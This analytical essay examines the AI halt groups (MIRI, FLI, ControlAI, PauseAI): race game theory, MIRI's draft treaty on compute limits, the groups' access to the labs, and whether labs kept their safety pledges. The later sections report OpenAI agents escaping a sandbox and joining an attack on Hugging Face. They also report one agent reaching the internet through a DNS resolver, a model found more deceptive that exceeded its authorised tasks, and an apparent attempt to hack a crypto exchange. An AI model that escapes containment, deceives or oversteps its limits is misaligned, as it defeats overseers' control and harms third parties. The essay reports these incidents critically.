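Anyone who thinks human extinction would be nine times as bad as winning would be good should therefore pause first. This is consistent with the claim that no country can safely stop alone, because "pausing" in the model means developing slowly and carefully. A country that pauses still has about an 18% chance of winning against an equal rival that races, while a country that halted would have none. Without that chance, the reason to go first disappears and Tan's result holds again.

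Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with FLI, and part of its evidence that governments are becoming more worried comes from FLI's own letters and polls. The paper predicts that adding more countries to its model would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

### Why a good lab might not be enough

Alex Amadori, in *The Three Filters*, takes the argument further than these models do. He works at ControlAI but writes that the essay gives his personal views, which mostly overlap with his employer's. He thinks that superintelligence would let whoever controlled it take over the world cheaply and permanently. A plan that relies on a responsible lab would then have to get past three dangers:

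- **War.** A country that expects to lose the race will treat its rival's success as the end of its own existence. It may begin with sabotage, but Amadori sees nothing that would reliably stop it from escalating to nuclear war.
- **Misaligned AI.** Competition pushes developers to make systems only as safe as they must be for customers to use them. A software engineer may accept an AI that cheats if the engineer can usually catch it. That standard gives little protection against failures that haven't happened yet.
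- **Permanent dictatorship.** If the lab solves alignment, its own government takes over the project before it is finished. If the government is slow, a foreign state steals the work, or a manipulative executive takes charge of the lab. Whoever ends up in control could rule everyone for ever.

Amadori concludes that only international coordination combined with mass awareness of the danger deals with all three. He also argues that officials who privately understand the danger would lose their positions if they demanded a slowdown without a broad base of support, perhaps as large as a voting bloc.

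His description of the third danger distinguishes a lab's character from its power. A lab's founders may keep every promise they make and still not be the people who decide how to use what they build. Staff who join a lab to have influence at the critical moment face the same problem.

Much of the rest of Amadori's argument depends on his assumption that the winner gains total and lasting control. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear arsenal, and that other analysts expect espionage to make any lead temporary. If they are right, a losing country has less reason to start a war. Amadori's claim that all alignment research speeds up AI capabilities is also too sweeping. His main example is the training method behind the first ChatGPT, which made models both better behaved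 and more useful, but one example isn't enough to support a claim about the whole field.

He also expects governments to seize AI projects and abuse them, yet he relies on governments to coordinate. He would say that countries watching one another are safer than one country acting alone. That is reasonable, but a treaty would still give a lot of power to the countries that ran it.

### What MIRI's draft agreement contains

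Scher and colleagues' draft has fifteen articles. It would begin with the United States and China, and other countries would join later. The first two countries would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under the council would run inspections and update the limits, subject to either country's veto.

The limits on training depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses:

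| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Needs no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The upper limit is a tenth of the one PauseAI proposed in 2024. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so its makers couldn't have trained it under these rules. The limit is this low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

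Inspectors would monitor the limits by controlling chips. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Somebody who secretly trained a model on 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because the supply chain depends heavily on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. They could use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared computations to check how people use the chips. If inspectors couldn't tell whether chips were being used for banned training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

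The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, or that would help people evade inspection. The ban covers better training methods, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the banned work. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would receive asylum.

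If a country or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, whether or not the offender had signed the treaty. A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt but leave the details open. Alignment researchers should have a record of solving problems over many years, and experts should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. There should also be strong safeguards against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Meeting these conditions could take decades. The list does not include FLI's condition of strong public support. Changing the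 agreement requires only the consensus of the Executive Council, so two governments could lift the halt on their own.

### Whether the agreement would hold

An advocate of racing quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* thinks compliance with any treaty would be "near-impossible to enforce", which is probably too pessimistic about small countries. Scher and colleagues point to the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed many of its uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and nobody could bomb an American or Chinese data centre without risking the kind of war the treaty is supposed to prevent.

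Under the draft, the Executive Council must approve any short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. The Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence operations, which might reveal a violation but can't compel anyone to stop. Katzke and Futerman concede that no realistic commitment device can change the payoffs when states think their survival is at stake. Penalties can make labs and weaker countries comply, but the two strongest countries will comply only if they believe that racing would hurt them.

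MIRI's *Summary* of the draft argues that countries that understand the danger might attack each other's projects even without a treaty, and that the agreement gives them alternatives to try first. That is a good argument for agreed procedures, but it doesn't make the threat of force against a superpower any more credible.

Cheating would be easiest on a small scale. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite hard to find. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden chips would exceed the computing limit in about 12 days. That wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, because the limit is deliberately low, and the same chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations. The inspections would work well if superintelligence took enormous computing power, but badly if it took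 little.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, in just over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval could produce the same abilities as one that is now large enough to be banned. This is why they want to restrict research, although they admit that doing so is normally a bad idea. They also admit that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI without attracting much attention.

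The draft is also out of date in another way. It lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues were describing AI coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could automate much of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive monitoring. A treaty signed now would probably have to be stricter than their draft.

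Even the original version of the treaty would be intrusive. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and a government that tracked them could abuse that power. They reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would threaten freedom much more. Even if that is true, the treaty would need independent courts or some other check on the inspectors. The draft leaves most such safeguards to each government.

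Inspections also put military secrets at risk. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes too many of these secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case, since it would need huge data centres that look different from civilian ones and that countries could keep separate from their military computers. They acknowledge that this would change if developers learned to train such a system across many sites.

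Critics of a halt often say that China would not join. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this argument after FLI's 2025 statement. It pointed out that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. But Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Both a company's investment plan and an outside assessment of the government's intentions are weak evidence of what China would sign. It is also unclear whether the United States would join, since the Trump administration says it wants global dominance in AI and the draft would require the country to give up its lead.

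A different objection is that a responsible lab does more good by staying in the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States spend extra time on safety at the critical moment and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China wouldn't attack first and that an American government would spend its lead on safety, which they see little sign it would do. Scher and colleagues add that the early AI systems a lab would use to speed up alignment research might not be trustworthy.

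These answers weaken the case for racing to win, but they don't show that a responsible lab should quit alone. If the lab would add little to the danger and could do some good by leading, it may be right to stay while it campaigns for rules that would stop everyone. The race argument therefore gives the halt groups much more reason to demand a treaty than to condemn a lab for continuing until there is one.

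### What earlier treaties show

Scher and colleagues found a precedent for nearly every article of their draft. They say these precedents show that such measures are politically and practically possible, but not that they will work for AI.

| Precedent | What it supports | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Powers accepted limits below what they already had, and scrapped dozens of large ships | Warships are much easier to count than training runs |
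| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970 | 191 countries joined, and inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities | India, Pakistan and Israel got the bomb without signing, and North Korea signed, withdrew and built one |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile factories | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
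| START I, 1991 | The superpowers gave up more than 4,000 warheads each, under inspection | Each could keep 6,000, enough to deter a cheat |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | Governments can restrict a new weapon early | It bans using and transferring the lasers, but not building them |

The nuclear treaties are the most encouraging precedents, because they show that rivals who deeply distrust each other can accept inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did a great deal of good even though four more countries acquired nuclear weapons. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a halt to AI development that failed even once might leave nobody alive to repair it. START I could tolerate some cheating because a few hidden warheads wouldn't have let either side win a war, whereas a hidden AI project might.

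A country that believed it would lose control of superintelligence would have no reason to cheat on a halt, whereas a country that cheats on a nuclear treaty gets a weapon it can control. A halt would therefore be easier to sustain than nuclear disarmament, but only among governments that shared this belief. Nuclear treaties are better evidence that inspections can work than that a complete halt would last.

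### How much of the case needs no distrust of the labs

Two honest labs in the first game would both welcome a fine on racing because it would raise each lab's payoff from 1 to 3. Honest governments would have the same reason to sign a treaty. The argument so far doesn't depend on distrust of the labs. The inspections would be necessary because governments distrust each other.

But a treaty could end the race without halting AI development. Countries could agree to proceed slowly, test thoroughly and share the benefits. Tan recommends something similar, with liability for unsafe deployment and shared winnings so that being first matters less. A lab that trusted its own safety methods would prefer such a treaty to a ban.

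MIRI's case for a halt that might last decades also depends on the premise that nobody is close to knowing how to align a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues give reasons for believing this but say that they don't fully defend it in their paper. The premise involves distrusting the labs' judgement but not their honesty.

The game also doesn't explain why the groups campaign among the public. If beliefs are the obstacle, convincing a few dozen officials in Washington and Beijing might be enough. Amadori and PauseAI think it wouldn't be, because officials who acted without popular support would fail. No model of the race can settle whether they are right, because that depends on how politicians behave.

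## What access the groups have had to the labs

If the groups campaign because they have no access to the labs, they should have started campaigning after the labs shut them out. MIRI and FLI are the best test of this because both knew people who founded the leading labs, in some cases before the labs existed. ControlAI and PauseAI began as campaigns in 2023 and had much less access to lose.

### MIRI's early contacts

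Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. By about 2003 he had decided that this assumption was wrong, and the organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, began working on how to make such an AI safe.

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, won MIRI's $10,000 prize for the doctorate he finished in 2008, according to the online biography *Shane Legg*. From 2006 MIRI also ran an annual conference with money from the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis, another of the founders, met Thiel there and secured his backing for DeepMind, according to LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people. The conference therefore helped launch one of the companies that MIRI now wants governments to restrain.

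In the years that followed, MIRI worked on the mathematics of alignment and aimed its outreach at people who might do technical work themselves. It did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. It also chose to give up some influence over lab researchers by keeping its research private by default, which left them little chance to adopt its methods. It did this because it feared helping someone build superintelligence sooner.

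### Why MIRI turned to the public

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI spent much of the next two years looking for other plans. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) dates Yudkowsky's admission of defeat to 1 April 2022, when he put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. He didn't think anyone could make the technology safe, so he decided to tell people not to build it. He began in February 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. He told TIME that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", and that he spoke out more because people listened.

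MIRI and OpenAI were still talking to each other at that point. In late 2022, Rob Bensinger wrote *A Challenge for AGI Organizations* on behalf of his colleagues Yudkowsky and Soares. They strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its alignment plan, though they disagreed with the plan, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. In the month of the Bankless interview, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes. Altman also sent Soares a draft of OpenAI's essay "Planning for AGI and beyond" and thanked him in the published version.

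Soares reproduced his notes on the draft in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023). He found that Altman had cut or reworded sentences to leave room for more views, sometimes including Soares's, but hadn't engaged with the arguments enough to change Altman's mind on the main disagreements. Soares had hoped for a longer exchange, and guessed that he hadn't gotten one partly because he wasn't blunt enough. MIRI had access to the head of a leading lab, who wanted its comments, but it had no leverage, and the result was some different wording in a blog post. This is only Soares's account, and Altman may have thought hard about the objections and found them weak.

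So nobody at OpenAI had shut MIRI out when Yudkowsky went public, and MIRI had lost faith in its own research more than two years earlier. Its lack of leverage may still have contributed to its new strategy, but Malo Bourgon did not mention it when he gave two main reasons for the strategy in January 2024.

MIRI had become less hopeful that anybody would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until human-level general AI. People outside the field were also taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown was TIME's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

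Until shortly before this, MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution than in a treaty, because a treaty's difficulties were so obvious. Bourgon still considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

Both reasons describe a change of belief. The second also partly supports a milder form of the position explanation, in which a group focuses on whoever will listen. MIRI had discovered that it could influence the public, which is different from discovering that it couldn't influence the labs, but either discovery would lead it toward public campaigning.

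According to a footnote to Bourgon's announcement, one dissenter at MIRI expected persuading the labs' decision-makers and building agreement among researchers to have more impact over the next one to three years than regulation. The dissenter also thought research was what MIRI did best. MIRI's leaders decided not to make persuading the labs the priority, even though MIRI's status as a charity limited the political work it could do.

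Bourgon was writing about a decision MIRI had already made, for readers whose goodwill it needed, so he may have presented the reasoning as tidier than it was. Soares's 2020 statement is better evidence because he was admitting an expensive failure, and MIRI did not yet have a new strategy to justify.

The groups have probably lost some access without any public record of it, since neither side has much reason to announce that an executive has stopped answering emails. All the signs that a lab leader was listening to MIRI in early 2023 concern OpenAI, so it is unclear whether anyone senior at DeepMind or Anthropic still was.

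### FLI's conferences

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had wider access than MIRI almost from the start. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind (Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) and Google's director of research on the scientific organising committee. The participants included Google's general counsel, as well as Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI at the end of that year. Yudkowsky and Soares also attended, and the programme listed Yudkowsky and Legg on the same panel about whether AI might rapidly improve itself.

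Within a week of the conference, the three DeepMind founders had signed an open letter alongside Yudkowsky and members of FLI. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) describes it as a call for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. A lab could easily support this because it meant doing more work rather than less.

It is hard to tell whether anyone at the Puerto Rico conference suggested halting AI development. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), no journalists attended, and the participants agreed not to share anyone's statements without permission. Most speakers later posted their talks, but the programme also left more than two hours each afternoon for free time and small groups on the beach, and nobody published minutes of those conversations.

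FLI held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, counted 150 participants, including Hassabis, Musk and Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The conference produced 23 principles for AI. GeekWire reported that Hassabis and Musk were among more than 800 early supporters of the principles. Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, also signed, and the number of signatories eventually reached 5,720.

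The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) say that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". They also call for strict control of systems that can improve themselves, and say that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, "rather than one state or organization".

None of the 23 principles calls for a lab to stop or slow down, or provides for inspections or penalties. A lab leader could sign them all without changing anything. The signatures show that FLI could get the right people to agree with it in public, but not what those people would do if FLI asked them to give something up.

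### FLI asks for a pause

In March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, FLI published a letter asking the labs for a major concession, a six-month pause. FLI was still appealing to the labs first, though in public, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't pause quickly.

Kahn (2023) found two chief executives of AI companies among roughly the first 1,100 signatories of the pause letter, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Neither company was training models that could rival GPT-4, so a pause would have affected them little and might have helped them catch up. Elon Musk also signed, and he announced his own lab, xAI, in July 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no leading lab paused because of the letter.

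The Decoder (2023) reported that Tegmark nevertheless considered the letter a success, because he thought it had made the dangers of AI a mainstream concern. By that measure, FLI had achieved more by addressing the public than by addressing the labs. But Tegmark chose that measure after the labs had ignored the request, and campaign organisers usually find some way in which their campaign worked.

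He went back to the American labs in 2025 with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which none of their chief executives signed. He says he personally invited each of them to sign, but he hasn't published whether or how they replied. The invitations suggest that two years of public campaigning hadn't cut him off completely, though sending someone a statement takes much less access than getting them to discuss it.

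Tegmark also approached the labs' staff. According to him, an employee of one of the top companies said he would sign if he weren't afraid of the effect on his career. So Tegmark invited lab employees to write to him privately and promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues, such as five or ten, did too. An OpenAI employee replied publicly that nobody there should feel intimidated, and knew of no pressure on colleagues who had signed a petition about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. This employee refused to sign because they thought superintelligence has no agreed definition and a prohibition would probably drive its development into secrecy. Tegmark's anonymous contact may have been wrong about the risk to his career, or may have worked for a less tolerant company. Either way, some of the people FLI failed to win over had heard its argument and disagreed with it.

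FLI had access to the labs for at least ten years but very little leverage over them. Over that time it asked first for research, then for principles, then for a pause, and finally for a prohibition. It may have given up on persuasion because lab leaders would sign only statements that required no sacrifice from them, or it may have become more frightened as the models improved. The timing of the 2023 letter fits both explanations equally well, and both could easily have contributed.

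### ControlAI and PauseAI

ControlAI grew out of Conjecture, a London start-up that worked on alignment and built its own AI products. Andrea Miotti worked on policy and strategy there before founding ControlAI, and Conjecture's chief executive signed FLI's letter. Miotti's time at Conjecture gave ControlAI industry expertise and contacts, but no power over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which had no reason to take instructions from a much smaller company.

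ControlAI went to lawmakers from the start. Nothing in its published plan suggests that it tried the frontier labs first and failed, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed to hear its case. It lacked leverage over the labs and had good reason to think that meeting with them wouldn't provide any. By 2023, MIRI and FLI had known lab founders for years without getting a single lab to slow down. Anyone starting a new group could see that, although Miotti, ControlAI's founder, may have preferred legislation for other reasons.

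PauseAI had neither access nor leverage. Its volunteers began with a protest and had no earlier relationship with a lab to lose. PauseAI's position explains its tactics better than the other three groups' positions explain theirs, since protest is one of the few tactics open to people with little money and no contacts in the industry. But protest wasn't the only option, because people without contacts can still apply for jobs at labs or publish safety research, and many who worry about AI have done one or the other.

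### Funders with ties to the labs

Several people who have paid for the halt groups' work have also invested in labs or founded them:

| Funder | Money for a halt group | Tie to a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Funded MIRI's early conferences | Early backer of DeepMind |
| Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of FLI | Helped to pay for FLI's 2015 conference | Held about 1% of DeepMind through his investment fund, and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 |
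| Elon Musk | Gave FLI $10 million for safety research in 2015 | Co-founded OpenAI and later founded xAI |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Gave MIRI $10 million in 2026, and was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which granted it about $9.8 million in 2019 and 2020 | Invested in Anthropic in 2021 |

These ties gave the groups some access to the labs but little control over them. The clearest case is Tallinn, who invested in DeepMind and could presumably get a meeting with its founders. But a 1% stake was too small to let him direct the company, and Google bought all of it in 2014.

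The money doesn't seem to have made the groups reluctant to attack companies in which their donors had invested. Moskovitz made his largest known gift to MIRI after it had published a book calling for an end to the work that Anthropic does. Thiel did turn against Yudkowsky. Gizmodo reports that in a September 2025 lecture Thiel described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and named Yudkowsky and Greta Thunberg as examples. Yudkowsky had gone public more than two years earlier, so the lecture can't have been what drove him to it.

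MIRI wasn't short of money when it changed course either. It wrote that donors gave so much in 2020 and 2021 that it needed no fundraiser for six years. It held one at the end of 2025, and estimated that about 350 people gave. The 155 who had given before provided 62% of the money, so many old supporters had evidently accepted the new strategy, but they did so after MIRI had adopted it. The fundraiser reached only 57% of its target, including matching funds, before the larger gifts arrived.

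FLI had even less need to worry about donors. In 2021, two years before the pause letter, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency then worth more than $600 million. The gift can't explain why FLI wanted a pause, but it meant that FLI could offend the labs and their investors without running short of money.

### Staff who move, and staff who stay

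The halt groups and the labs have also drawn on the same small circle of people. Victoria Krakovna, who helped found FLI and organise its 2015 conference, later worked on AI safety at DeepMind. Miotti moved the other way, from an AI company to a campaign. These moves make it likely that people in the groups and the labs knew each other.

MIRI's staff has changed more than any other group's. For 2026, MIRI projected spending $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, most of it on governance, though it still supports a little technical work on alignment. Its communicators and policy researchers would be less able to give a lab technical help. MIRI could therefore find it hard to leave its new strategy, even if a lab offered the serious exchange that Soares had wanted from Altman.

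## Whether labs have kept their voluntary safety promises

Labs could deserve distrust for three reasons. Their leaders might make safety promises they never intend to keep. They might promise sincerely but break their promises when keeping them would put the lab behind a competitor. Or they might keep every promise and still leave people in danger because they promised too little. If labs break their promises because of competition, that supports the race explanation as much as the distrust explanation, because an honest lab would face the same pressure.

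### Google DeepMind's late safety report

Google and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The companies promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to be open about their safety evaluations. According to Fortune (2025), they could make exceptions where openness would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The companies also promised to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" helped to assess the risks.

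Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model available, on 25 March 2025. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* gives a timeline of what Google then disclosed about safety testing. At first it published nothing. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card (a document describing how a company built and tested a model) because the release was "experimental". On 9 April Google didn't answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, and on 28 April added a mention of outside testers without naming them.

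PauseAI protested at Google DeepMind's London office that June. On 29 August it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, signed by 60 British parliamentarians, which called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported, the letter asked Google to do three things:

- treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it;
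- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each model, and say when they did so.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. But it told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it to the public (*60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*).

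PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of its promise to assess risks and explicitly breaking its promise to explain the role of governments. The second accusation is stronger, because for months Google didn't explain whether governments were involved. The first is harder to prove, because Google says it tested the model internally before release, the signatories had to consider outside evaluations only where appropriate, and the commitments set no deadline for publishing a report. Google's August reply was true but misleading, since most readers would assume that a safety check happens before release. A few months later, Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before releasing it.

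Competition between labs is a weak explanation for this case. Google would have had to delay Gemini 2.5 Pro only if the report wasn't ready, and it could have started the report earlier. Answering a journalist's question would have taken almost no effort.

Google wasn't the only lab to fall short. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico found that three of them hadn't yet given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), OpenAI affirmed that it remained committed to its promises from both summits. Later that year it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had stronger models by then, so the argument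 is reasonable as far as danger goes, but it also means that the lab decides which of its models a promise covers.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a much more demanding promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out safeguards that Anthropic would need before its models reached certain levels of ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original policy as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

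Anthropic kept part of this promise, even though doing so was burdensome. In May 2025 it turned on stricter safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that in some cases it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and added the safeguards as a precaution. A lab that wanted to avoid its promise could have used the same uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing.

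Meanwhile, Anthropic was relaxing other parts of the policy. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, the same month it turned on the stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring them to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that too few employees could steal a model to make much difference to the risks in question. Each change has a plausible reason, but most made the policy easier to comply with.

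On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic said it made the change because the thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

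The policy still contains two firm promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case. This approach is close to the best strategy in the trust dilemma.

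People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced that policy before reaching the higher levels at which it expected trouble, and says it always meant the policy to change as it learned more. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change from inside the company, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The defence accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people that impression.

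A company that can withdraw a promise before it becomes burdensome hasn't really bound itself, so anyone who relied on Anthropic's promise in 2024 was wrong to do so, even if everybody at the company was sincere. Anthropic was unusually open about its reasons, which makes this the clearest case of competition leading a lab to abandon a promise. But the ambiguous thresholds would have been a problem even for a lab without competitors, so competition can't be the whole explanation.

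### OpenAI's pauses and its lobbying

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical". In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with High abilities until it had sufficiently minimised the risks. A model with Critical abilities would also need safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never planned to release it. An internal group advises on which safeguards are enough, but OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice.

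The stricter promise became relevant in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI had also lost control of some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that in July thousands of them broke out of a sandbox, a walled-off testing environment, and hundreds joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks while it improved its controls. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it also moved resources to safety.

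On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced the improvements, another agent got out. It was supposed to have no internet access, but it found it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, which looks up website addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until it had closed the gap and attacked its own system to look for others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates this second pause from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

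OpenAI paused training without a legal order, while its competitors were free to continue. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that lawmakers and experts were pressing the labs to slow down, but that President Trump had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". So competition doesn't prevent every unilateral pause. But both pauses followed embarrassing and possibly expensive incidents, and neither lasted much more than two weeks. A lab whose nearest competitor is months behind can stop for two weeks without losing its lead.

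OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. This is good evidence that OpenAI's safety standards are not only for show, because the company cancelled a launch to meet them. But OpenAI had already trained the model, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. People who fear that a dangerous system could escape before release will find a cancelled release less reassuring than cancelled training.

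OpenAI's disclosures also count in its favour. It published a technical report on the September escape and admitted to dozens of earlier incidents. But Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about it. Outsiders can't tell how many incidents they would learn about from OpenAI alone.

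OpenAI's earlier record fits MIRI's complaint that companies call for regulation while lobbying against it. TIME reported in June 2023 that while Altman was publicly calling for regulation, OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to class its general-purpose models as high-risk, a category with stricter rules. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that such rules should be federal. Neither action broke a safety promise, and a company can sincerely want regulation and dislike a particular bill. But when a lab helps defeat binding rules, the public has to rely more on the lab's voluntary promises.

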